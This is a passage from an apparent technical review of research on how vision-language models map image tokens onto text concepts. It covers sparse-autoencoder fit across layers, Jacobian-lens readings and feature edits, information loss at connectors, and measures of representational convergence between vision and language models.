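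The error and the share of active features fell through the middle layers, while the rate of matching descriptions rose steeply. All three measures levelled off around layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens do not fit the language model's features in the early layers but gradually come to fit them. A model built on Llama does not show the same pattern, so the exact layer may be specific to Gemma.

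The description test is the strongest part because it shows that images activate text-trained features with appropriate meanings in a frozen language model. But it has no baseline for how often the descriptions would match the wrong picture, and a judge who needs only one match among three descriptions will sometimes find one by chance. The test also can't distinguish a rich concept of a dog from a feature that mainly promotes the word "dog", because both would get similar descriptions.

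Vector length complicates the reconstruction results because the formula for Eₗ does not adjust for it. For the same relative accuracy, an image token ten times as long as a word vector has an error 100 times as large. The dictionaries also came from the base version of Gemma, before instruction tuning, though the comparison with plain text partly accounts for this.

A high error in an early layer may also mean that the dictionary comes from the wrong layer. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens at the input most resemble word vectors from later layers, which already contain some context. If the same is true of Gemma, a dictionary from layer 18 might describe the image tokens at layer 2 better than layer 2's own dictionary does. The late match that Venhoff and colleagues found would then mark the layer where text reaches a form that image tokens had from the start.

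### An early reading in GLM-5.2

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues applied this approach to a far larger model, the 743-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, which they joined to the encoder of Kimi K2.6. They first trained the connector on conversations about images, then used reinforcement learning on 16,384 mathematics problems printed as pictures, with a reward that depended partly on whether the answer was correct.

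The resulting system works well. On MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many academic subjects, GLM-5.2 scored 56.8% with images and 42.3% on the same questions without them, compared with about 12% for random guessing. Images helped most where they held data that the question did not repeat. On the related benchmark MMMU, adding images raised accuracy on accounting questions from 36.7% to 56.7% but lowered it on art questions from 63.3% to 56.7%. GLM-5.3, with its own connector, also benefited from images on MMMU-Pro, scoring 62.9% with them and 41.9% without.

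Accuracy also varied with the size of the language model when the encoder stayed the same. With Qwen3 models, MMMU-Pro accuracy rose from 31.9% at 4 billion parameters to 45.3% at 14 billion, then levelled off, although accuracy without images hardly changed. So some of the system's ability comes from the language model. But this could be the ability to reason about an object after recognising it, and Lee and colleagues wanted to know where recognition happens.

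Lee and colleagues found, much as Schwettmann and colleagues had, that image tokens at the input resemble single words no more than random vectors do. Schwettmann and colleagues took this as a sign that translation happens inside the language model. Lee and colleagues instead came to think that the concepts arrive from the encoder and connector, in a form that word vectors are badly suited to reveal.

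Their main evidence comes from the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed to find concepts that a language model is in a position to put into words. The logit lens compares an early vector with the output direction for a word, as if no layers lay between them. The Jacobian lens corrects for those layers by estimating how a small change in the early vector would affect the word's final score. Lee and colleagues' version uses the direction

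**v**(w, l) = average of ∂(**u**(w) · **h**(final)) / ∂**h**(l)

where **u**(w) is the row of the output matrix for the word w, **h**(l) is the vector at layer l, and **h**(final) is the vector at the last layer. The average is over 23 images. The lens then gives an image token the score **v**(w, l) · **h**(l).

In two photographs of dogs on grass, the logit lens ranked "grass" above "dog" on almost every patch in the early layers, and began to rank "dog" higher on the dog patches only in the middle of the model. The Jacobian lens ranked "dog" higher on those patches from layer 12 of 78, and still ranked "grass" higher on most of the grass.

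Because a language model may favour one of the two words regardless of the image, Lee and colleagues also compared "dog" with "cat" on six photographs of each animal. They subtracted the rate at which "dog" won on cat photographs from the rate at which it won on dog photographs. The Jacobian lens distinguished the animals from the first layer, while the logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50. This is a better test than the grass comparison, but twelve photographs of two animals are limited evidence for a claim about concepts in general.

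They supported the lens with an intervention, adding the Jacobian direction for "cat" to the image tokens covering a dog, at a fifth of the tokens' average length. The score for "cat" overtook the score for "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 tests, and the written answers changed to "cat". Random directions, the output direction for "cat", and the average difference between cat and dog images changed at most one answer in 24. Adding the Jacobian direction to the words of the question instead changed no answers. In 11 of 12 tests the altered model still gave the dog's colour correctly, so the intervention left at least some other information about the image intact.

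Finally, a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, separated object patches from background patches using the connector's output. Its score was 0.96, the probability that it ranks a random object patch above a random background patch. Adding information from all 78 layers of GLM-5.2 improved the score by at most 0.03.

### Whether the concepts arrive from the vision side

The Jacobian lens can read "dog" from a vector in which the language model has yet to assemble the concept. Suppose that an image token has three numbers, for fur, snout and dog. It enters as (1, 1, 0), and a later layer adds the fur and snout values to the dog value, giving (1, 1, 2). If the word "dog" depends only on the third number, the logit lens gives 0 at the start and 2 at the end. But increasing any of the three numbers at the start would increase the final dog value by the same amount, so the Jacobian direction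 is (1, 1, 1) and its score at the start is

1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2

A token that arrived with the concept complete, as (0, 0, 2), would also score 2, so the lens score doesn't show whether the language model built the concept or the vision side supplied it.

The same thing happens whenever the remaining layers act linearly. If **h**(final) = **Ah**(l) for some matrix **A**, the Jacobian direction is **A**ᵀ**u**(w), and its score is

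(**A**ᵀ**u**(w)) · **h**(l) = **u**(w) · (**Ah**(l)) = **u**(w) · **h**(final)

This equals the model's final score. If the later layers are linear and the model outputs "dog", an early reading of "dog" is therefore guaranteed, however much processing those layers do.

The result is informative because real layers are not linear. One averaged direction separated dogs from cats in several photographs, so the relevant information was already present and fairly easy to extract. That would be surprising if the connector delivered something as raw as pixels or edges. The evidence supports the limited claim that it takes little nonlinear processing to get from the image tokens to the right word. It does not show that the tokens already contain the concept the language model uses.

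It also does not show that the early representation is shared with text. Gurnee and colleagues averaged their lens over 1,000 text prompts, so their directions describe what vectors in text tend to make a model output. Lee and colleagues averaged over images that had passed through the connector, so their "dog" direction is the one that makes an image token lead to "dog". The word "dog" in a sentence need not lie along that direction. Fitting the lens on text and applying it to image tokens could test this, but Gurnee and colleagues report that text-fitted lenses give mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model.

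The intervention has a related weakness. The Jacobian direction is by definition an efficient way to raise the score for "cat", so it is not very surprising that adding this direction produces "cat". Adding the average difference between real cat and dog images at the same strength almost never changed the answer. GLM-5.2 can therefore respond strongly to a direction that may be only a small part of how cat and dog pictures differ.

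Lee and colleagues' results on smaller models count against generalizing their conclusion. The Qwen3 models used the same frozen encoder and the same type of connector, and they also answered questions about the test images correctly. But in the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions, the researchers found little in the early layers with the Jacobian lens, and adding its directions changed at most one answer in 12 at any strength. Perhaps the separately trained connectors delivered the concepts in a less accessible form, or these language models did more of the processing themselves. In either case, successful recognition does not require what Lee and colleagues found in GLM-5.2. They note that the models differ in family and training as well as size, so the contrast doesn't establish an effect of scale.

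Separating objects from background is much easier than identifying them. The probe would need only a signal marking where something stands out to score highly, and that signal would be the same for a dog, a cat and a teapot. A probe trained to distinguish many kinds of object would address the question more directly, especially if it were also tested on kinds it had not been trained to recognise.

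### Separating the encoder from the connector

Even if the concepts come from the vision side, Lee and colleagues' design does not separate the encoder's contribution from the connector's. They probe from the connector's output onward, and their connector has a nonlinear layer, so the argument that a linear connector adds no new linear distinctions doesn't apply. Running the same probe on the encoder's own vectors would show how much the connector added.

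Some of Lee and colleagues' other results suggest that the connector matters a good deal. They kept the encoder and GLM-5.2 frozen and trained the connector further on 1,000 examples of matching a point in one picture to the same point in another. Accuracy on a related benchmark task rose from 26.2% to 56.4%. The encoder must already have captured much of the necessary information, and GLM-5.2 must have been able to use it, but the connector had not been passing it on in usable form. Similar training on visual similarity raised accuracy from 57.8% to 84.4%. The information that reaches the language model depends partly on the tasks used to train the connector, as it did when Krojer and colleagues trained one to answer only "top" or "bottom".

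The early stages of training support the same conclusion. In the Qwen3 experiments, the loss stayed on a plateau between roughly 0.95 and 0.80 for hundreds of steps, then dropped sharply to between 0.16 and 0.18. Removing the images raised the loss to about 4, so the connector was already passing on useful information during the plateau. Lee and colleagues suggest that it had not yet put this information into a form the language model could interpret. The encoder's vectors for each picture stayed the same throughout and only the connector was changing, so the later improvement had to come from the connector.

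Lee and colleagues adapted the connector from Kimi's, which had been trained for a different language model. If concepts are readable early in GLM-5.2, that may be partly because Kimi's connector had already learned to convert them into a form a language model can use.

The inherited alignment was rough, at least for the Qwen3 models. Lee and colleagues fitted an affine map from Kimi's word vectors to those of each new model, but it left 77% to 89% of the new vectors' squared length unexplained, so most of the adjustment had to come from later training. Still, this starting point makes it harder to interpret the result as connecting an encoder and a language model that had developed separately. Training a second connector from random weights and comparing the two with the same lens would show whether the inherited alignment matters.

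Language had probably shaped the encoder as well, which came from Kimi K2.6. Kimi's developers describe an earlier version, K2.5, as natively multimodal, with continued training on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens. According to third-party notes on the technical report *Kimi K2.5*, that version's encoder derives from SigLIP, which learned from pairs of images and text. If K2.6 inherited that encoder, its visual concepts had been exposed to language long before Lee and colleagues froze it. The same limitation applies to CLIP, the encoder Venhoff and colleagues used.

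An encoder's training on captions is therefore a separate source of alignment, which freezing does not remove. It could align images and text even if the new connector only performed a simple translation. Results with BEIT and DINOv2, which are not trained directly on captions, suggest that some overlap survives without that training. But Lee and colleagues' early reading has no counterpart with an encoder of this kind, so it can't show whether vision alone would produce concepts that a language model can use so readily.

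Results from frozen models may also be a poor guide to ordinary vision-language models, in which the language model usually trains too. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 70 encoders with three small language models. They trained each connector alone, then together with the language model. The encoders' ranking by loss in a connector-only stage correlated only weakly with the final benchmark results (0.27 to 0.43). An encoder that suits a frozen language model is often not the one that works best after the language model has also trained.

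## Forcing image tokens towards text, and what is lost

Venhoff and colleagues found that image tokens in a frozen Gemma model fit text features only in the later layers. In VISTA (Visual Interpretability via SAE Transfer Alignment), Kravets and colleagues kept that design, training only a linear connector, but added a loss term that directly rewards this fit. Since nothing else changes, comparing training with and without the term shows how text-like image tokens become by default and how far a researcher can deliberately raise the usual measures.

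### Switching alignment on

The added term is the error that existing SAEs trained on text make when reconstructing the image tokens, averaged over the first five layers. Kravets and colleagues tried three language models (Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) and three image encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA). DINOv2 and I-JEPA learned from images alone.

Without the added term, both Gemma models behaved as Venhoff and colleagues had described, but Llama did not. Its image tokens had a high reconstruction error and activated too many features in every layer, and the most active features rarely matched the image. With the term, image tokens in all three models resembled text in both reconstruction error and number of active features from the first layer. The threefold rise in the matching rate was the average for DINOv2 with the smaller Gemma. With the term, the rate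 was 0.63 on ordinary images and 0.58 on sketches, paintings and clip art, which were rare in the connector's training data.

The Llama result shows that ordinary connector training does not reliably produce text-like features. But a frozen language model can still answer questions from image tokens that a text dictionary describes badly. With DINOv2 and no added term, Llama answered 41.0% of the questions correctly on GQA, a benchmark about objects and their relations, compared with 43.5% for the smaller Gemma.

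Some of the misfit may come from vector length, though, because this error measure penalises long vectors. Long vectors also tend to push more features past their activation thresholds. The added term may therefore have worked partly by shrinking the image tokens. Comparing their lengths with and without the term would test this.

A high match between image and text features can also result from training for it. In the finished VISTA model, dog patches activate dog features from the first layer, but the same frozen language model showed no such match without the added term. Someone who examined only the finished model might credit it with an early, abstract concept of a dog.

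When the connector had to use text features, however, the loss on the answers was apparently enough to select fitting ones. This suggests that the features Llama uses for cats in text also help it answer questions about pictures of cats, which is some evidence that it reuses a text concept.

The effect on benchmark scores depended on the language model. The table gives scores without and with the added term. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in the picture, and its F1 score combines precision and recall.

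| Language model | Encoder | GQA | POPE F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | CLIP | 43.0 → 41.0 | 80.2 → 75.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | DINOv2 | 43.5 → 42.1 | 72.5 → 74.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CLIP | 49.6 → 44.2 | 82.5 → 77.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | DINOv2 | 47.4 → 47.3 | 83.0 → 82.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CLIP | 41.3 → 44.5 | 76.5 → 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DINOv2 | 41.0 → 51.6 | 78.5 → 83.3 |

With I-JEPA, GQA scores also fell in both Gemma models and rose in Llama. Making image tokens more like text therefore does not consistently lower scores on these tests. But the questions in GQA and POPE are mostly about things that have names, so these tests are poorly suited to detecting the loss of visual details that have no name.

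### Locating and editing objects

Kravets and colleagues also took the most active features that described an object in each of 380 photographs and checked whether the patch that activated each feature most strongly lay inside that object's bounding box. With the smaller Gemma, it did in 92.7% of cases for DINOv2, 70.2% for I-JEPA and 20.1% for CLIP. If the boxes covered a fifth of the picture on average, a random patch would do as well as CLIP.

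They attribute CLIP's low score to its training, which compares whole pictures with whole captions and so does little to keep information at its original location in the image. That can't be the full explanation, because CLIP's score rose to 0.642 with the larger Gemma. Still, CLIP was the only one of the three encoders trained on language, and it scored lowest with every language model, so training on captions evidently isn't what makes patches easy to read in text features.

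The editing tests used 100 photographs. To remove an object, the researchers subtracted the text SAE's direction for it from the image tokens in its bounding box. To replace it, they added the direction for something else. Both edits had a strength of 10 and applied to the first two or three layers. A language model then scored the new description: 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it worked but the description contained invented details, and 2 if it worked and the rest was accurate. These are the average scores with the smaller Gemma, without and with VISTA's added term:

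| Encoder | Localisation (with the term) | Removal | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.38 → 0.18 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.34 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.81 |
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.22 → 1.43 | 0.06 → 1.46 |

Among methods that edit features inside the vision encoder, the best scores were 1.06 for removal and 0.99 for replacement. In one of VISTA's successes, "a cat sitting on a couch with a pillow" became a dog on a couch with a pillow. Removing the cat instead of replacing it produced a person in a white shirt and a red scarf who was not in the photograph.

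Kravets and colleagues present these edits as causal evidence that image tokens share the space of text features. The results show more than a low training loss would, because no connector was trained to make its output easy to edit, and CLIP's connector failed the test despite being trained with the same added term. Text directions can evidently control the language model's output about one part of a picture.

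These results are weaker evidence of what an unedited dog patch contains. The language model is frozen and already responds to the dog direction in text, so adding a large amount of it could produce the word "dog" whatever the patch held before. Removal is the better test in principle, because it should work only if the cat direction carries information about the cat. But if the cat feature has an activation of 3, subtracting 10 leaves −7, which pushes the model away from cats as well as removing the feature. Setting the activation to zero would be a cleaner test.

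The comparison without the added term has a similar problem, because it used the same strength. Adding a perpendicular edit of length 10 to an image token of length 10 turns the token by 45 degrees. If the token has length 100, the same edit turns it by only 6 degrees, and little of the edit would remain after the model rescales the token. So part of DINOv2's improvement could come from shorter image tokens, and testing several strengths would show how much.

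In three further examples, adding directions for sadness, sleep and danger to the image patches showing a dog changed the answers to questions about it. For instance, the answer to whether the dog was safe to approach changed from yes to no. This goes a little beyond naming, but a direction that only favours words about danger would have the same effect.

### What the connector loses

If connectors fit images to text, visual details that are hard to name should be the most likely to be lost. The connector might discard them, or it might pass them on and the language model might fail to use them.

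A connector like the first LLaVA's need not discard anything. It turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096 with a matrix **W**, and as long as the columns of **W** are linearly independent, another matrix recovers the encoder's vector exactly:

**z** = (**W**ᵀ**W**)⁻¹**W**ᵀ**h**

Even a very text-like image token could then contain everything the encoder supplied, though perhaps as small differences that are hard to use. This may not hold for connectors that compress, such as the one in Idefics2, which reduces 576 patches (about 664,000 numbers) to 64 image tokens (about 262,000 numbers).

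Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured the loss in LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. They first compared each picture's k nearest neighbours before and after the connector:

overlap = (number of neighbours in both lists) / k

The overlap was around 50% for LLaVA and Idefics2, with a maximum of 61.6%, and only about 10% for Qwen2.5-VL.

A connector can change which pictures are nearest neighbours without losing information. If three pictures are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second is nearest to the first. A connector that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 moves the second picture to (3, 0), so the third becomes the nearest, but dividing by 3 would undo the change. This matters in practice. When Li, Tang and colleagues searched for pictures of the same bird species, the share of searches with a correct result in the top five *rose* from 11.7% before Qwen2.5-VL's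 connector to 26.4% after it. The share fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2. Bird species differ in fine detail, so these falls are some evidence of a real but moderate loss of detail in those two models.

Their second method was to train a network to rebuild the encoder's patch vectors from the connector's output. The average error on one set of photographs was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. The Qwen2.5-VL figure is suspicious because the researchers standardised the vectors, so if the error is an average over their entries, always guessing the mean would give an error of about 1. Qwen2.5-VL could hardly answer questions about images if its connector destroyed all the image information, so the network had probably failed to learn the reverse mapping. Li, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate information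 loss in the connector from the limits of the rebuilding network.

The errors do predict some of LLaVA's mistakes. On photographs taken by blind people, its answers were less accurate when the error was high in the patches that contained the answer, but not when it was high elsewhere. This is evidence against the explanation that some photographs are just harder. When asked for the fifth number in one picture, LLaVA wrongly answered "18". The correct digit was 8, and some of the patches showing it were among the ten with the highest error. The study shows that connectors can damage detail the model needs, but not that they damage detail without a name more than detail that has one, such as this digit.

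Training can also change the encoder. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, compared the encoder SigLIP before and after its training as part of LLaVA-OneVision. The original encoder did better on all six visual tasks than the output of the trained encoder and connector. For example, the original scored 59.1 on dividing a picture into objects, while the output of the trained pair scored 51.1. The best vectors inside the language model scored 54.6 on that task, and they beat the original encoder on matching parts of objects, 46.1 to 41.6. Choosing the best of many vectors favours the language model, but some of the apparent loss at the connector was evidently reversible.

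### What the language model leaves unused

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced the same information through a model by training simple classifiers on the output of the encoder, the connector and the language model. They then compared the classifiers' accuracy with that of the model's written answers. For common objects in LLaVA-1.5, accuracy was 98.0% at the encoder, 97.5% at the connector, 92.8% at the language model and 93.6% in the written answers. For dog breeds and bird species, the corresponding figures were 92.1%, 88.0%, 30.0% and 27.3%. On these finer distinctions, accuracy therefore fell by about 4 points at the connector and by nearly 60 at the language model.

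Breeds and species have names, so a missing word can't explain this failure. Chandhok and colleagues found that only 0.17% of LLaVA's 665,000 fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds, and they suspect that the connector and language model had too little training in linking such details to names. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on breeds rose from 31.0% with a 7-billion-parameter language model to 49.4% with a 34-billion-parameter one. Which visual details a vision-language model can use seems to depend on how often its training required them, as well as on whether a word for them exists.

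Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, chose tasks that need no expert knowledge and little language. They used models in which only the connector had been trained, on LLaVA-1.5's data, to join the chat model Vicuna to a frozen encoder. To test the encoder alone, they mostly compared its vectors directly, with no extra training. In the matching tasks, the right answer was the point whose patch vector was most similar to that of the reference point. These are the results with DINOv2:

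| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching parts of objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Matching points in two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Judging which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Matching parts by function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Matching art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Finding the odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

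On most of these tasks, the full model did about as well with a blank image as with the real one, or better. Fu and colleagues repeated the direct comparison inside the model on four tasks, and it still worked on the connector's output and through most of the language model's layers, so the connector had not discarded the information. The earlier study *Vision language models are blind* (2024) also found most of the visual information intact after the connector. Fu and colleagues trained each component separately on 5,000 examples per task, adjusting the same number of weights each time. Training the language model helped most on nearly every task.

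This is good evidence that the language model fails to use information it receives, at least in models of this kind. But whether it uses the information depends on the form in which the connector delivers it. Lee and colleagues more than doubled a frozen GLM-5.2's accuracy at matching points by retraining only the connector.

Information can also be lost in the language model's layers. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tested whether a classifier could tell if a video was running forwards or backwards. Accuracy was 73.1% at the encoder and 71.3% after the connector, so here too the connector preserved most of the information it received. Accuracy then fell from 66–68% in the language model's early layers to 51–53% in the late ones, close to guessing.

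A classifier's success also doesn't show that a model is neglecting the information the classifier finds, because the model may have no way of using it in that form. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reports that the middle layers of three vision-language models often encode a right answer that the model doesn't give. Transplanting a whole layer's encoding did not correct the answer, so the classifier detected something that the model's own processing did not depend on.

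### Detail without a name

*BabyVision* (2026) makes a strong version of the prediction about unnamed detail, that models translate pictures into language before reasoning and lose whatever language can't express. Shahgir and colleagues tested models on unnamed points and squiggles, and their results support the claim that models depend on words but not the claim that the detail is lost. When they compared vectors inside the language model, after the connector, these still matched most of the squiggles that the model's answers got wrong. Reasoning in words lowered accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL matched 57% of squiggles when it answered directly but only 38% when it reasoned step by step, because it invented descriptions that misled it.

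Named and unnamed things can also differ in ways unrelated to naming. A pedal, for example, is probably easier to pick out than a joint in a bicycle frame. Faces make a closer comparison, and Shahgir and colleagues used generated pictures of both celebrities and unknown people. The same model matched 85% of the celebrities and 66% of the strangers, while its internal vectors supported correct matches for 93% and 74%, a gap of about 8 points for both groups. In the smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, the gap was 20 points for celebrities and 30 for strangers. Names clearly matter in the smaller model, but the larger one's difficulty with strangers seems to lie mostly in its vectors.

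Teaching the model names is a better test because the shapes stay the same. Shahgir and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3-VL to name individual squiggles, but never to compare two pictures. Its accuracy at matching squiggles rose from 29% to 86% when the names were ordinary nouns such as "cup", to 70% with human names and to 63% with random strings such as "0QK2Z2". A random string has no established meaning in text, so the benefit can't depend entirely on linking a shape to an existing concept. The model seems to need some label that it can assign to each picture and then compare.

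It can also learn to do without one. After training on 1,000 pairs of squiggles, the same model matched 98.7% of new squiggles. It also matched 63% to 99% of mazes, depending on their complexity, although it had not trained on mazes.

It is less clear whether text-likeness itself causes the neglect of unnamed detail. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Language Overwrites Vision* that it does. They found the few directions along which caption vectors vary most and removed those directions from image tokens. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52.8% to 45.6%, but the captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present. A linear classifier recognised objects better from the altered image tokens, which Saini and colleagues take as a sign that text had been masking visual detail.

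However, removing directions can't add information. Like a linear connector, it can't make a new distinction linearly readable, so a linear classifier could have done as well on the original image tokens. The improvement shows that large, uninformative components made the classifier harder to fit. When Saini and colleagues applied the logit lens, removing those components changed the readings of some patches from "a" and "by" to "doorway" and "refrigerator". In that sense, the image tokens became more like text about the picture. The researchers mainly removed a generic component that text and images share, so the result doesn't show that expressing a picture through text concepts hides its details.

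VISTA's added term could provide a more direct test. A researcher could train two connectors that differ only in this term and compare them on squiggles and familiar shapes. If text-likeness causes the loss of unnamed detail, the more text-like connector should do worse mainly on the squiggles. Comparing the internal vectors would then show whether the detail had disappeared or the language model had stopped using it.

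## Similarity that exists before any connector is trained

Training a connector might create the correspondence between images and text, or it might use one that already exists. If vision models and language models arrange concepts in much the same way before they are connected, training only has to align the two arrangements. The success of Merullo and colleagues' linear connectors hints at such a similarity, but those connectors were trained on captions, so comparing models that have never been connected is a cleaner test.

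Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that separately trained networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. Photographs and sentences record the same events, so dogs appear near leads in both. A network that learns which things occur together should therefore learn similar relations between concepts from either source. Huh and colleagues prove this for an idealised learner, assuming that each event has exactly one image and one description and that neither loses any information. Real captions don't meet this assumption because they leave out most of a picture. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) also notes that earlier work had no proof for the self-supervised training methods that developers use in practice.

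### Counting shared neighbours

The axes of a vision model's space have no fixed relation to those of a language model's, so comparing the vectors number by number would be meaningless. Huh and colleagues compare neighbours. They take n captioned pictures, give the pictures to one model and the captions to the other, and find the k nearest pictures to each picture and the k nearest captions to each caption. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, the same overlap that Li, Tang and colleagues measured before and after a connector. Here is a made-up case with five items and k = 2:

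| Item | Nearest pictures | Nearest captions | Share in common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | sheep, dog | 0.5 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 1 |
| Sheep | dog, wolf | wolf, tractor | 0.5 |
| Tractor | sheep, dog | sheep, dog | 1 |

The score is 4/5, or 0.8. Wolves look like dogs, but people often write about them alongside sheep, which lowers the agreement. Neighbours chosen at random would score k/(n − 1) = 2/4 = 0.5 on average, so 0.8 is weaker agreement than it sounds.

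Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and k = 10 nearest neighbours, for which the chance score is about 0.01. Their best score was 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. They leave open whether this means strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences. Their main evidence for convergence is that language models that predict text better also agree more with vision models. With an image-only encoder such as DINOv2, the researchers use the captions only to match pictures with texts, so this agreement cannot come from training on the pairs.

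### Calibration, dataset size and the choice of measure

Some similarity scores rise with the size of a model even when the two models have nothing in common. One of these is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the full tables of similarities between all items. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its average value for randomly paired items as

√(d₁d₂) / (n − 1)

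where d₁ and d₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two models use. With 1,024 items and 100 dimensions each, this is about 0.10. With 400 each, it is 0.39. Researchers also tend to report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models offer more pairs to choose from.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects by shuffling the items many times and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They find the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed and rescale the real score s to

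max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

The correlation between CKA and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to one another, but not on the distances between them.

Shi and colleagues dispute the first half of that result. They found that the threshold τ follows whichever layer has the most effective dimensions, so the correction can remove or reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, it changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, though with only three sizes to compare. In the Pythia family, the correlation changed only from 0.93 to 0.89. At fixed layers, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families they tested.

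But trends at a fixed layer are fragile too. Shi and colleagues also compared models at their middle layers, after subtracting the average score for shuffled items. When they left out a step that clips extreme values, the trend in the BLOOMZ family reversed for both measures, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Such a trend is a poor basis for predicting what larger models will do. There is much stronger evidence that image and text features are more similar than expected by chance.

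The size of the dataset matters even more. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the neighbour count for DINOv2 and a language model while searching a growing number of items. With few items, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be the only other car. With millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make of car, so their nearest neighbours no longer match.

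| Comparison | Items searched | Overlap (k = 10) | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huh and colleagues, best pair | 1,024 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Koepke and colleagues | 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.01 |
| Koepke and colleagues | 15 million | 0.008 | under 0.000001 |

Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 under the same expansion, so the fall isn't inevitable. When k was held at 1% of the items, the overlap between images and text stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues therefore conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but order the details differently.

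As the set grew from 256 to 16,384 pictures, the median overlap between vision and language models fell by about 91%, from 0.091 to 0.0085. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to the fact that a fixed k tests finer distinctions in a larger set. At the rate they measured for pairs of vision models, overlap would fall by about 58% over the same range, and with random pairing it would fall by 98%. Agreement about details is therefore much weaker between vision and language models than between vision models, but it isn't absent.

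Poor captions explain some of the gap. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 1,024 items at a time. Scores were above 0.3 with clean, human-written captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Across 21 language models, the correlation between overlap and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.66 with detailed captions and 0.46 with Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so the captions' accuracy may matter more than their detail.

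Koepke and colleagues also found that longer captions increase agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Even then, agreement on the full ranking of distances was only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models, compared with 83–92% on CKA, which a few broad directions dominate. Herbst and colleagues likewise found that about 100 dimensions were enough to capture most of the overlap, although the language models had 1,536 to 5,120.

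It is less clear that scale produces the agreement. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The way a model is trained evidently matters a good deal, since *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* reports that a text encoder with 109 million parameters aligned better with vision than language models 660 times its size that were trained on more than 100 times as much text.

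### Matching without a single pair

If images and text have similar arrangements, it should be possible to match them without any captioned pictures. Suppose a vision model places dog and cat 1 unit apart, dog and aeroplane 4, and cat and aeroplane 4.5. A language model has three unlabelled words A, B and C, with A and B 4.6 apart, A and C 4.1, and B and C 0.9. Matching A to aeroplane, B to cat and C to dog leaves a difference of 0.1 in each distance, and the squared differences add up to 0.03. Swapping dog and cat raises the sum to 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.53, so the first matching fits better.

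Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) did this for real models in *It's a (Blind) Match!*. For each class, they averaged the image vectors and, separately, the vectors of several text prompts for its name. They then searched for the matching between image and text averages that best preserved the distances between classes. Ten classes have about 3.6 million possible matchings. With DINOv2 as the image model, they matched 80% of the classes correctly on the photo collection CIFAR-10 and 100% on another, CINIC-10, where chance is 10%.

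Averaging by class requires someone to have sorted the photographs first. When the researchers replaced the classes with clusters found by an algorithm, the best combination still classified 51.1% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. For larger problems, they used the true matches to select sets of classes that the two models arranged alike, and accuracy still fell as the sets grew. The results on these larger problems show that some sets of concepts can be matched, but are weak evidence about a typical set.

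Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, went from classes to individual pictures and captions. None of the pictures they used for fitting had its own caption among the texts. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the image vectors into 30 clusters, and do the same for the text vectors.
2. Match the clusters so that their arrangements agree as well as possible.
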